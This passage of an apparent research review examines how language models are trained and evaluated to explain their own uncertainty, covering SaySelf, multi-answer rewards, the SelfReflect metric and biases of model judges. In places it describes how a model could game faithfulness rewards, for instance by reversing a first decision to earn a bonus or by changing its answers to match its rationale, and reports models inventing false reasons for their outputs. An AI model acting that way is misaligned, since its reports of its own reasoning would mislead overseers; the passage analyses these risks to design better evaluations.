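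In RLMF's second stage, another model rewrites the confidence numbers as hedges such as "probably", which kept faithfulness at 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen. The hedges show a reader which sentences the model's answers would support if it were asked again, but RLMF does not produce uncertainty rationales that would explain what the model might say instead.

### Training a model to list its alternatives

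A list of answers with probabilities would show the reader the alternatives. Damani and colleagues found that their single-answer model already divided its confidence among different answers to some extent. They ran the model several times on each question and added up its average confidence in each distinct answer. On HotpotQA the totals were close to 1, as they should be when only one answer can be right. On other datasets they were often above 1, so the model was too confident in answers that contradicted each other.

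Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a model to write the whole list in one response. The model reasons about several possibilities, then gives K different answers, each with a confidence. The reward is

R = number of correct answers − (1/K) Σ (cᵢ − correctᵢ)²

In one of the paper's examples, a patient is coughing up blood and has chest pain and a fever. The model lists pulmonary embolism at 0.45, pneumonia at 0.35 and tuberculosis at 0.20. The dataset's accepted diagnoses include pneumonia and tuberculosis but not pulmonary embolism. The reward is therefore 2 − (0.45² + 0.65² + 0.80²)/3, or about 1.58. A single-answer reward would have counted only the first diagnosis, which was wrong.

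Training of this kind may be needed because reinforcement learning for correctness tends to narrow the range of answers a model gives. For one patient, 30 runs of a correctness-trained model produced only three different diagnoses. This is also a problem for methods like SaySelf that build rationales from disagreement among a model's answers, since heavy training for correctness may leave little disagreement to describe.

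Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers in one response, and compared it with three separate runs of a single-answer RLCR model. On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the three answers included the correct one for 27% of questions, versus 22% for the separate runs. The single response also used about a third as many tokens, 622 instead of 1,782.

Calibration of the first answer varied by task. Compared with the single-answer model, ECE was about the same on medical diagnosis (0.01 compared with 0.02), better on programming problems (0.37 compared with 0.53), and much worse on HotpotQA (0.31 compared with 0.13). Puri and colleagues found that even after training, the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, although the correct answer was usually not on the list. Listing answers can also make the first one less accurate. On medical diagnosis, accuracy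 fell from 55% to 43%.

Such a list resembles the answer distribution, but the reward compares it with the reference answers. If a model answers 1948 in 30% of its runs but could learn to recognize that answer as wrong, the reward favours listing it with a confidence near 0. The list would then be well calibrated but misrepresent how often the model gives each answer. The list also leaves out the reasons for doubt. The model may discuss them in its reasoning, but as with RLCR, no part of the reward checks what it writes there.

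### Rewarding the explanation itself

The obvious way to reward good rationales is to have another model grade them. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, warns that these graders can favour plausible explanations over faithful ones, because they see only the text and not the process that produced the answer. A grader might well give a higher score to a neat story about confusing two prizes than to an admission that the model cannot tell why it is unsure.

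Some researchers instead reward explanations for their effects. *FaithLens* (2025) trains a model to detect and explain claims that a source text does not support. An explanation gets a reward if it helps a weaker model reach the correct verdict. This encourages clear and informative text, but an explanation can be useful to another model without describing how the model that wrote it reached its verdict.

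*Why2Speak* (2026) comes closer to rewarding faithfulness. It trains models to decide whether to intervene or stay silent, with the reward

R = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

Here "dep" indicates whether the model's decision after its full reasoning differs from its decision when the reasoning is cut short. A correct decision gets a reward of 1, or 1.3 if completing the reasoning changed it. This discourages reasoning that only justifies a decision already made. But a model could get the bonus by starting with the wrong decision and then reversing it. An honest explanation that confirms a sound first decision gets no bonus.

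*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) tests the content of explanations more directly. Its training method changes one factor in a prompt and checks whether the model's decision changes too. The model gets a reward for mentioning the factor in its explanation if it affected the decision, and for leaving it out if it did not.

A similar reward might work for uncertainty rationales. For the Curie question, the training code could add a reminder that her physics prize was in 1903. If the model then stopped answering 1903, the code would reward a rationale that mentioned confusion between the prizes. The test would be imperfect, since the reminder would also help a model that had chosen 1903 for another reason.

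Checking the alternatives named in a rationale would be simpler. GRPO already generates a group of responses to each question, and Liu and colleagues note that these can also be used to estimate the model's confidence. The same responses could be used to check whether the model gives 1948 as an answer, and how often. A reward could also be based on Kirchhof and colleagues' SelfReflect metric. Either reward would need a safeguard, because a model can also make its rationale match its answers by changing the answers. If it learned to give 1948 every time and express no doubt, its text would match its answer distribution perfectly.

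## How can a rationale be checked against a model's own answers?

SaySelf's reward does not score the content of a rationale, so Xu and colleagues tested rationales separately. They sampled several answers to each question and sorted them into clusters. GPT-4 then compared each rationale with those answers and rated its faithfulness from 1 to 10. They used 100 questions from each dataset, favouring those whose answers formed several clusters.

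On HotpotQA, SaySelf's rationales averaged 8.3, while the baselines scored between 5.1 and 6.7. On StrategyQA, SaySelf scored 5.5 and the best baseline scored 8.1. People also rated some rationales, and the rank correlation between their ratings and GPT-4's was 0.89.

The ratings concern distributional faithfulness, so a good rationale for the Howard Centre question would mention both 1948 and 1903.

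### The same procedure writes and grades

This test largely repeats the procedure that produced the training rationales, in which GPT-4 also read clustered samples and described how they differed. A mistake that affects both stages therefore won't lower the score. If the clustering groups the answers 1920 and 1948 together, GPT-4 may never see 1948, either when it writes the training rationale or when it grades the trained model's rationale.

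A judge that sees one response from each cluster, but not the cluster sizes, also can't check frequencies. It can't tell whether a rationale is right to treat 1948 as a more likely alternative than 1903.

Favouring questions with several clusters also means the test rarely covers false alarms. For example, a model's rationale might name a rival year for a question the model answers identically every time. That rationale would be unfaithful, but the sample would include few such questions.

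GPT-4 may also rate text more highly when it resembles its own. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favour models trained on the judge's own writing. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers. The three large models then compared the copies two at a time.

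A judge's bias is the amount by which its win rate for its own student exceeds the average win rate that both judges in the pair give that student, divided by that average. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's bias is 10/50, or 20%. Averaged over both students and two benchmarks, the bias was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Repeating the experiment with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the same pattern.

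The bias is therefore common but not universal, and SaySelf's poor result on StrategyQA shows that GPT-4 did not favor its own student on every dataset. The human ratings also provide partial protection against bias. However, if GPT-4 gave every SaySelf rationale an extra point, its rank correlation with the human ratings of those rationales would stay the same, because their order would not change.

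### What a correlation of 0.89 can hide

A rank correlation of 0.89 sounds like close agreement, but a judge can reach it with only a rough sense of quality. Suppose people rank a large number of rationales, and the judge correctly sorts them into k groups of equal size but orders the rationales within each group at random. The expected rank correlation is

1 − 1/k²

With three groups (bad, fair and good), this is 1 − 1/9, or 0.89. GPT-4 may well have done better than this within groups and worse between them. The correlation alone doesn't show which happened.

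*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a similar result for a judge used to choose the best of several responses, tested on 5,000 prompts with four responses each. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels across all responses, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt, because much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts. The judge also gave equal scores in 67% of pairwise comparisons. Picking the response it scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect picking would have achieved.

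Random variation in the scores is less of a worry for SaySelf. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small GPT models score the same responses 50 times and found that about 45% of the variance in scores was noise. A single score of 9 may therefore be higher than a single 8 only by chance, but averaging over 100 questions reduces the noise. Even if individual scores had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 0.35, far less than the gap of 1.6 between SaySelf and the best baseline on HotpotQA. However, averaging doesn't correct for a flaw that the judge misses every time.

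### Predicting the next answer

Kirchhof and colleagues built SelfReflect to avoid asking a judge for a rating. They start from the idea that a perfect summary of a model's answers should be as useful as the answers themselves for predicting what the model will answer next. A summary that leaves out an answer the model sometimes gives, or adds one it never gives, makes a reader's predictions worse.

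In their notation, A stands for the sampled answers, S for the summary and B for the model's next answer. An ideal summary satisfies

I(S; B) = I(A; B)

where I is *mutual information*, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They prove that this is equivalent to p(B | S) = p(B | A), meaning that the summary and the samples lead to the same prediction of the next answer.

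There are too many possible sentences to compare predictions of entire answers, so SelfReflect removes one word at a time and compares predictions of that word. In theory, this loses no information. Changing one word at a time can turn any answer into any other of the same length, and the predictions for the missing word determine how much more or less probable each change makes the answer. If the summary and the samples give the same predictions for every missing word, they also imply the same relative probability for every pair of answers and, because probabilities add up to 1, the same probability for each answer.

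The paper illustrates the test with the question of who was Australia's first prime minister:

1. The model being tested answers the question 50 times. Most answers name Edmund Barton, and some name "Edmund Deakin".
2. It also gives a summary: it is 70% sure of Barton, elected in 1901, but it could also be Andrew Fisher or Edmund Deakin.
3. The model answers once more, and the test removes a word from this new answer, leaving "The first Australian Prime Minister Edmund _ was elected in 1901."
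4. A second model, the judge, reads the question and the summary and predicts the missing word.
5. The same judge makes the prediction again, but with the 50 sampled answers in place of the summary.
6. The test measures the distance between the two predictions.

These are the probabilities in the illustration, with the remainder grouped as "other words":

| Missing word | Predicted from the summary | Predicted from the samples | Difference |
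|---|---|---|---|
| Barton | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| Deakin | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Fisher | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Other words | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Fisher gets almost no probability from either source because his first name doesn't fit the sentence.

The distance is the *1-Wasserstein distance*, the least amount of probability that one would have to move to turn one prediction into the other. Here it is 0.10: the summary gives Deakin 0.10 too much, and moving 0.08 of that to Barton and 0.02 to other words would make the columns match. Because the test treats all pairs of different words as equally far apart, the distance is half the sum of the differences:

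W = ½ Σ |p(word | question, summary, rest of answer) − p(word | question, samples, rest of answer)|

The SelfReflect score is the average of W over all the removed words, and lower is better. The standard version of the test uses 50 new answers to each of 1,000 questions and removes each word in turn, except very common ones such as "the".

The judge, by default the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, might already have information about who the first prime minister was, but it uses the same information for both predictions, so much of the effect should cancel out. Chat models also tend to put almost all their probability on a single word, which would leave almost none for synonyms. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore flatten both predictions with a temperature of 5. If only two words were possible, this would turn probabilities of 90% and 10% into about 61% and 39%.

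A second example, with seven sampled answers about who received the first Nobel Prize in Physics, shows which faults raise the score. Four answers name Wilhelm Röntgen, two name Hendrik Lorentz and Pieter Zeeman, and one names Henri Becquerel:

| Summary | SelfReflect score |
|---|---|
| Röntgen | 0.102 |
| Most likely Röntgen, but possibly Lorentz and Zeeman or Becquerel | 0.084 |
| The same, with Röntgen's discovery of X-rays | 0.078 |
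| Most likely Becquerel, but possibly Lorentz and Zeeman or Röntgen | 0.092 |

Naming the alternatives makes the biggest difference. The last summary names the same people as the second but presents the wrong one as most likely, and its score is worse by 0.008. A judge without cluster sizes would miss this kind of error. Mentioning X-rays improves the score by almost as much, 0.006, although a reader who only wants a name might not care.

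### How well the metric works

Kirchhof and colleagues tested whether SelfReflect ranks better summaries above worse ones. For each of 3,000 factual questions, they sampled 50 answers from Qwen2.5 7B. Gemini 2.0 Flash then wrote a good summary of each set of answers and several kinds of worse summary.

They compared SelfReflect with a model judge whose prompt followed SaySelf's. It listed the sampled answers, told the judge to consider how often each one occurred, and asked for some reasoning followed by a score from 0 to 10. The table shows how often each method gave the better summary a better score:

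| Better summary | Worse summary | Model judge | SelfReflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Key facts changed | 98% | 99% |
| Good | Some possibilities or details left out | 47% | 93% |
| Detailed | Details removed | 60% | 93% |
| Alternatives, with words such as "most likely" | Most common answer only | 19% | 85% |
| Alternatives, with words such as "most likely" | Alternatives joined by "or" | 35% | 73% |
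| Alternatives, with percentages | Alternatives joined by "or" | 35% | 80% |

The judge was very good at spotting false content but poor at almost everything else. The fourth row matters most for uncertainty rationales. When one summary named the alternatives and the other gave only the most common answer, the judge scored the first higher only 19% of the time.

Equal scores also count as failures, so a figure below 50% does not necessarily mean that the judge preferred the worse summary. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found this pattern in judgments of how relevant passages are to a search. Given a better and a worse passage, the model Gemma chose the better one 50% of the time, called a tie 44% of the time and chose the worse one only 6% of the time. When it chose one, it was right 89% of the time. Kirchhof and colleagues' judge may likewise have given many pairs the same score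 out of ten.

If ties are the main problem, showing the judge both texts at once could help. In a test with two responses per prompt, Landesberg found that direct comparison achieved 61% of the possible improvement, compared with 21% for separate scores. Xu and colleagues could have asked GPT-4 to choose which of two rationales better matched the samples instead of rating each one alone.

SelfReflect's advantage does not depend on Gemini's writing style. Kirchhof and colleagues wrote summaries by hand for another 334 questions, and SelfReflect ranked the good summary above the almost-good one 95% of the time, compared with 54% for the judge. Using the full prediction also improves the metric. When a simpler version compared only the probabilities of the removed word, the success rate on the Gemini summaries fell from 93% to 86%.

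These tests assume that Kirchhof and colleagues' idea of a good summary is the right one, so they also asked people. Raters saw a question, ten answers sampled from the model Phi-4, and two summaries, and chose the one that better summarized the answers. Five people rated each pair, with 200 questions in all. The table uses Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. The first two columns compare each method with the majority of raters:

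| Summaries compared | Model judge | SelfReflect | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Good and bad | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Good and a single ordinary answer | −0.06 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Good and a single-pass summary | −0.02 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The judge again did well on the easy comparison and was at chance on the subtle ones. SelfReflect came close to the level of agreement between people throughout. It could slightly exceed that level in the third row because the majority of five raters is steadier than any single rater. People agreed only moderately on the subtle pairs, so there isn't always a settled answer about which summary is better.

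The judge did better than SelfReflect in one test. Kirchhof and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, for which a model's answer distribution is four percentages. A summary might put C at 54%, B at 32% and A at 14%, so they could calculate exactly how far its percentages were from the real ones. They created summaries of varying quality, some overconfident and some with random percentages, and checked how well each method ranked them. On individual questions, the judge had an average rank correlation of 0.76 with the exact distances, compared with 0.65 for SelfReflect.

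The judge's lead came from one of the two models they tested. For Gemma 3 12B, the judge scored 0.80 and SelfReflect 0.66, but for Qwen2.5 7B both scored 0.56. When they averaged the scores for each kind of summary over the whole dataset before ranking the kinds, both methods ranked them perfectly for Gemma, while for Qwen SelfReflect scored 0.93 and the judge 0.72. A judge can evidently compare a few explicit percentages with a list of answers, but a SaySelf rationale gives one confidence for the answer and no percentages for its alternatives.

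### What a good score leaves open

A summary that lists all 50 sampled answers could get an excellent SelfReflect score because it contains the same information as the samples, but it would be too long for most readers. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the length of the summaries and some examples along with the score.

The score also has no natural scale. The best summary in the Nobel example still scored 0.078, partly because it left out the details of Zeeman's work and partly because of noise. A score of 0.09 could be good for one model and poor for another, so scores need a baseline on the same questions, such as the model's ordinary answer without a summary. Scores for single questions are also noisy. Even when two summaries are clearly different, SelfReflect sometimes gives the worse one a better score, so its designers average over 1,000 questions.

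The score does not measure truth. The summary in the illustration gets credit for mentioning "Edmund Deakin" because the model's answers also mention him, even though Australia's second prime minister was Alfred Deakin and the model has mixed his name with Edmund Barton's.

The test also does not check the reason a rationale gives for the model's doubt. A false reason would not worsen the score unless it affected the judge's predictions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much a model's explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour on other inputs, which could catch such errors. In its example, a model assesses two patients for heart disease and gives different answers, which indicates that age was a deciding factor. An explanation that mentioned age would have helped to predict the difference.

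If a rationale attributes the model's uncertainty to Welwyn's designation as a new town in 1948, the equivalent test would be to ask the model about several other towns that have both a founding date and a later designation. If the explanation is right, the model should often give the later date for those too. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also found that models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their behavior better than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This is a reason to be wary of using GPT-4 to write another model's rationales, as SaySelf does.

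Computing time is a smaller obstacle. The standard version of SelfReflect takes 67 minutes on eight A100 processors, but a rougher version with 10 samples, 10 new answers and 500 questions takes nine minutes. Using fewer new answers makes little difference. On one set of questions, SelfReflect scored the good summary above the almost-good one 94% of the time with one new answer, compared with 99% with 50. But with only one reference sample, the test no longer works as intended, because that answer is a perfect summary of itself and mentioning any alternative worsens the score.

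### Reading SaySelf's scores again

The judge in these comparisons was Qwen2.5 7B with a reworded version of SaySelf's prompt. GPT-4 is much stronger and may miss less, so the 47% and 19% are not estimates of its error rate. But they show that on easy cases this kind of test can look reliable, and even agree well with human judgments, while failing on the distinctions that matter for a rationale.

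SaySelf's lead on HotpotQA is too large to be noise. It is reasonable evidence that SaySelf's rationales are more closely related to the model's answers than the baselines' are, but much weaker evidence that they include the main alternatives or give each one the right weight. SaySelf has no lead on StrategyQA. A yes-or-no question has only two possible answers, so a baseline could cover both with a generic admission of doubt, but that would not explain SaySelf's own low score.

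SelfReflect could test the rationales more precisely with a few changes. A trained SaySelf model writes a rationale in every response, so the samples and the new answers would have to include only the answer. Otherwise the test would also remove words from the rationales, and reward the model for repeating its own phrases. The sampling temperature should be 1, not the 1.2 that SaySelf used for its training data. The test should also include questions that the model always answers the same way, so that invented doubts count against it.

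The comparison would then need four texts for each question:

| Text given to the judge | What its score would show |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | The baseline |
| The answer with its own rationale and confidence | How much the rationale and confidence add together |
| The answer with its own confidence and a rationale from another question | How much comes from the confidence and a general tone of doubt |
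| A summary of the model's sampled answers | Roughly the best score to hope for |

If the second text scored no better than the third, the details of the rationale would not help a reader predict what else the model might answer, however highly GPT-4 rated them.

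## Do trained models report their own knowledge gaps?

Kirchhof and colleagues used SelfReflect to test whether 20 language models can describe their own answer distributions. Most models did no better with a single-pass summary than with a plain answer that mentioned no alternatives. Nearly all did better when they were first given a set of their own sampled answers.

### Describing answers without sampling them

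The questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real Google searches) and SimpleQA (obscure facts), with 1,000 from each. One prompt asked for the main possible answers and how likely they were, or for a single answer if only one was plausible. Another asked the model to reason about the possibilities first. The table gives SelfReflect scores multiplied by 1,000, where lower is better. The last two models are reasoning models, which always reasoned before summarizing:

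| Model | Plain answer | Single-pass summary | Single-pass summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 94 | 94 | 92 | 87 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 96 | – | 108 | 90 |
| Qwen3 8B | 103 | – | 104 | 89 |

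Of the 16 models without built-in reasoning, only three gained a point or more from a single-pass summary, and none gained more than two. All four reasoning models scored 1 to 12 points lower with the summary than with a plain answer. When given 20 samples to read, 19 of the 20 models improved, and the smallest, Qwen2.5 0.5B, stayed the same.

Consistency in a model's answers doesn't explain the result, even though a plain answer is the best possible summary when a model always gives the same one. On SimpleQA, Qwen2.5 72B gave the same answer every time to only 18% of the questions, yet its plain answers scored 95 and its summaries after reasoning scored 100. Its summaries of 20 samples scored 87. Length doesn't explain the result either. Across the 16 models, single-pass summaries averaged 195 characters and summaries of ten samples averaged 175.

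*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar result for the strength of a model's hedges. Across seven models and five datasets, reasoning training alone did not make hedges match the models' uncertainty any better. Three ways of estimating a model's confidence also gave different results for the same reasoning, so a model may have no single level of uncertainty for its words to match. SelfReflect avoids part of this problem by defining its target as the answers the model gives when sampled.

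### Alternatives that the model never gives

The summaries can fail to match the model's sampled answers, even though they often look right. Asked when the Colombian municipality of Valdivia was founded, Qwen2.5 72B reasoned about the possibilities, then gave July 16, 1679 as the most likely date and August 15, 1679 as an alternative. The ten sampled answers that Kirchhof and colleagues print for this question range from 1616 to 1886, and none is in 1679. In another case, the summary gave 1988 as the year of the artist Tatsuo Miyajima's first solo exhibition but included possible dates as early as 1986, although all ten sampled answers were 1988.

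To see how common such mismatches are, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash sort 1,500 questions by whether Qwen2.5 72B's sampled answers agreed, and by whether its summary after reasoning gave one answer or several. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of summaries in each row that gave several answers:

| Sampled answers | Summary gives one answer | Summary gives several | Share of summaries with several |
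|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 18% | 36% | 67% |
| Disagree | 7% | 39% | 85% |

Kirchhof and colleagues describe the summaries as nearly independent of the answer distribution. If they were fully independent, both shares would be 75%, so the gap of 18 percentage points could be a sign of some self-knowledge. But part of it comes from mixing easy and hard datasets. SimpleQA has both more disagreement among samples and more summaries with several answers, which would produce a gap even if the model could not tell one SimpleQA question from another. Splitting the results by dataset removes this effect:

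| Dataset | Summaries with several answers when samples agree | When samples disagree |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 58% | 81% |
| Natural Questions | 71% | 80% |
| SimpleQA | 91% | 88% |

The average gap within a dataset is about 10 points. On TriviaQA it is 24 points, too large to be chance with 500 questions, so the model can partly identify which trivia questions it answers inconsistently. On SimpleQA the model hedges on almost every question, and the gap disappears.

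The table's scoring is too strict about false alarms. Gemini could count the samples as agreeing even if one or two differed, so some summaries marked as false alarms may mention a real but rare alternative. The scoring is also too lenient about matches. The Valdivia summary counts as a success because both the summary and the samples contain several answers, although they have no date in common.

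The summaries misrepresented what the model would usually answer, but they can still be useful because some of the extra possibilities they listed were correct. On Natural Questions, another model judged that the correct answer appeared in 71% of plain answers, 74% of summaries written after reasoning, and 76% of summaries of samples.

### Training on 10,000 summaries

Perhaps models need training to write such summaries. Kirchhof and colleagues had a model summarize its own sampled answers to 10,000 questions, then used those summaries to train Qwen3 8B, with its reasoning mode off, to write them in a single pass. They tried supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO) and both in sequence. In each DPO pair, the summary was the preferred response and the plain answer was the rejected one.

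They ran the experiment once with training questions from Natural Questions (NQ) and once with questions from TriviaQA. They then tested each model on its training questions, on new questions from the same dataset and on the other dataset. Scores are again multiplied by 1,000:

| Training | NQ-trained: training questions | NQ-trained: new NQ | NQ-trained: TriviaQA | TriviaQA-trained: training questions | TriviaQA-trained: new TriviaQA | TriviaQA-trained: NQ |
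|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain answer) | 93 | 94 | 95 | 98 | 95 | 94 |
| SFT, 5 passes over the data | 90 | 92 | 96 | 96 | 96 | 92 |
| SFT, 20 passes | 87 | 93 | 98 | 92 | 98 | 94 |
| DPO, 20 passes | 96 | 96 | 97 | 99 | 97 | 95 |
| SFT, then DPO | 97 | 97 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |

With 20 passes of SFT, scores on training questions improved by six points in both experiments. On new questions, the NQ model improved by one point and the TriviaQA model got three points worse. The models probably memorized the alternatives for particular questions and learned only the style of a summary for the rest. DPO made scores worse even on training questions. Other settings for the combined method did no better than SFT alone.

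The second row has the only sign of a more general gain. After five passes, the model trained on NQ improved from 94 to 92 on new NQ questions (lower is better). But the model trained on TriviaQA improved by the same amount on NQ, and both models got a point worse on new TriviaQA questions. The gain therefore depends on the test questions rather than the training questions, and may come from a change of style that happens to suit NQ.

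The way the DPO pairs were built may also have limited what the model could learn. When all the samples agree, a good summary is an ordinary answer, so the two texts in the pair have nearly the same content. When the samples disagree, the preferred text is the one with more alternatives, but the pair doesn't contrast the model's real alternatives with invented ones. For the Howard Centre question, pairing a summary that names 1948 and 1903 with one that names two random years would teach that distinction more directly.

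### Why SaySelf's results look better

Xu and colleagues reported much better results for SaySelf's single-pass rationales, which GPT-4 rated highly on HotpotQA. On questions that have no answer, SaySelf's average confidence was 0.50, against 0.74 in the comparison condition.

The lower confidence is encouraging, since SaySelf's fine-tuning data contain no unanswerable questions. But no answer to such a question can be right, so the ideal confidence is 0. The test also measures only the confidence score, so it doesn't show whether the rationale is correct. A model could lower its confidence because a question is oddly worded and still write a rationale that identifies the wrong problem.

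The choice of questions probably explains some of the difference between the two papers, since Xu and colleagues favoured questions with several clusters of answers. If Kirchhof and colleagues had kept only such questions, Qwen2.5 72B would have correctly given several answers 85% of the time, and the results would not have included its 67% false alarm rate. Using a model as the judge may also have favoured SaySelf, because a model judge can miss omitted alternatives.

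The choice of model is a less likely explanation for why training failed, since SaySelf's main model, Mistral-7B, is about the same size as Qwen3 8B. Who wrote the training text could matter more, because GPT-4 wrote SaySelf's rationales. But Qwen3 8B's summaries of its own samples were already good, at least with reasoning turned on, so poor examples are probably not the main reason.

SaySelf started from nine times as many questions. A model trained on more questions, with fewer passes over each, should be less likely to memorize and more likely to learn a general method. This difference could matter a great deal, and Kirchhof and colleagues' experiment cannot rule that out.

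SaySelf's reinforcement learning stage probably didn't teach the model to name its alternative answers, because the reward doesn't score the rationale. RLMF rewards agreement with the model's own samples, but it applies that reward only to the confidence.

Neither paper scores a SaySelf model with SelfReflect, a comparison that would settle the matter. Researchers would train one copy of a base model on GPT-4's rationales and another on the model's own summaries, using the same questions, and test each copy before and after reinforcement learning.

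### Knowing how sure, but not what else

Training seems to work better for a model's stated confidence than for its list of alternative answers, possibly because the model already computes and uses something like confidence, whereas listing its likely answers would require information that it normally produces only by answering repeatedly.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models use their confidence to decide when not to answer. They gave four models 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four options each and recorded the probability each model gave its chosen option. Separately, they showed each model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-level scale. They then repeated the questions with abstaining as a fifth option.

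GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. Its accuracy was 69% on the questions it answered, compared with 64% on all questions. Its earlier confidence, based on the option's probability, predicted whether it would abstain far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. When this confidence was 0.1 higher, the chance of abstaining was about 12 percentage points lower.

To test whether the confidence signal inside Gemma 3 27B affects abstention, researchers changed the signal directly. They averaged the network's activations over 25 high-confidence questions, subtracted the average over 25 low-confidence ones, and added or subtracted the difference while the model answered new questions. The model abstained on 28% of questions without this change, 7% with the strongest shift towards high confidence, and 67% with the strongest shift towards low confidence.

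The models' stated confidence only partly reflected this signal. It correlated with probability-based confidence at between 0.3 and 0.4, and each measure helped predict abstention even when the other was known. In Gemma, a linear probe of the activations just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in probability-based confidence. Adding either measure to the activations did little to improve predictions of the other.

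This is good evidence that models have internal information about how sure they are, but it doesn't show that they can explain it. The questions also supplied the alternatives, so no model had to come up with its own. The same activations only weakly separated Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.59), so even a perfect report of them would miss many errors.

Kumaran and colleagues argue in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that the stated number comes from a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. A model could evaluate 1920 this way without retrieving 1948. That would explain how it can state a useful 60% and still name the wrong rival year, although their experiments did not test rationales.

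### A reason can be right by luck

Even a perfect list of alternatives would not explain why a model's responses vary. To give the true reason for its doubt, the model would have to describe something about its own computation.

*LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* tests this ability with tasks whose solution is known. It fine-tunes Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b to answer without writing any reasoning. In one task, a table gives each Greek letter a number and another table gives each number a colour. Given two letters, the model must subtract the smaller number from the larger and name the colour for the result, but the instructions never mention subtraction. If the letters stand for 9 and 4, the answer is the colour for 5.

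The models learned the tasks, but for all except a simple sorting task, they made up wrong reasons for their answers. For a small board game with an unusual capture rule, they invented rules that did not exist. When the models could reason in words during reinforcement learning, they learned to play the game, but their reasoning about its rules stayed incoherent or wrong.

In a variant of the colour task that used addition instead of subtraction, the model often described the rule correctly. But it had guessed addition about as often before any training, so the correct descriptions were not good evidence of self-knowledge. The same problem affects uncertainty rationales. "I may be confusing this with a related event" is a sensible guess for almost any question about a date, so a model could produce it without detecting a gap in its own knowledge.

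These results may not apply to every model. The training was narrow, and the models often failed at slight variations of the tasks, so they may not have learned a general rule they could describe. The long chess training also damaged their ability to explain anything about chess. A commenter on the post expects larger reasoning models to do better. The post also mentions earlier work in which models correctly reported how heavily they had learned to weigh different features of a house when estimating its price.

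Describing likely answers is also a different task from describing a computation, because a model could do it by considering what it would say, without any access to how it works. But when a model lists alternatives in a single pass, each one can influence the next, whereas separate samples are independent. This may partly explain why the reasoning models listed possibilities that rarely appeared in their samples.

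### Learning how to sound unsure

If a model's rationale does not come from its own computation, it may come from the kind of text the model was trained on. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) looked for the training data that influences a model's stated confidence. For each question, they retrieved ten training documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a confidence and the number the model gave. To estimate which documents influenced the output more, they compared the direction in which training on each document would change the model's parameters with the direction in which training on the output would change them.

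The score is the number of comparisons won by documents about the subject, divided by the number won by documents about confidence. It was 0.78 for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2, so documents about the subject won only 44% of the time. It was 1.42 (59%) for the smaller OLMo2 7B and 1.16 (54%) for the older OLMo 7B. The 13B model may therefore have learned its confidence partly from text that merely contains words like "confidence", but this was not true of OLMo models in general.

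The method is approximate because a search for shared words can miss relevant documents, and the similarity of two directions is a noisy estimate of influence. When Xia and colleagues repeated the calculation without the confidence number in the output, the overall score for the 13B model fell only from 0.78 to 0.75. They take this as a sign that the method is robust. But it also suggests that the score depends mostly on the question, answer and prompt, and so is little help in explaining why the model chose one number over another.

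Fine-tuning on uncertainty rationales could add to the problem, because it supplies tens of thousands of examples of how doubt sounds. One way to check for real causes is to change the question and see whether the rationale keeps up. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* does this by inserting a random adjective or adverb into the input and measuring how much the model's uncertainty changes:

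Δu = |u(X) − u(X′)|

Here X is the original input, X′ is the input with the extra word, and u is the entropy of the model's predictions. The test checks whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. If the method is faithful, its explanations should mention words with a large effect on the entropy more often than words with little effect.

For the Howard Centre question, one could insert the word "new" and ask when Howard founded the new town that contains it. If that word made the model much less certain because 1948 became more likely, a faithful rationale should mention the word. The test can detect a cause of uncertainty in the question's wording, but not a gap in the model's knowledge that no single word affects. A rationale also gets credit for mentioning the word even if it explains the word's effect falsely.

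### Does the number follow the rationale?

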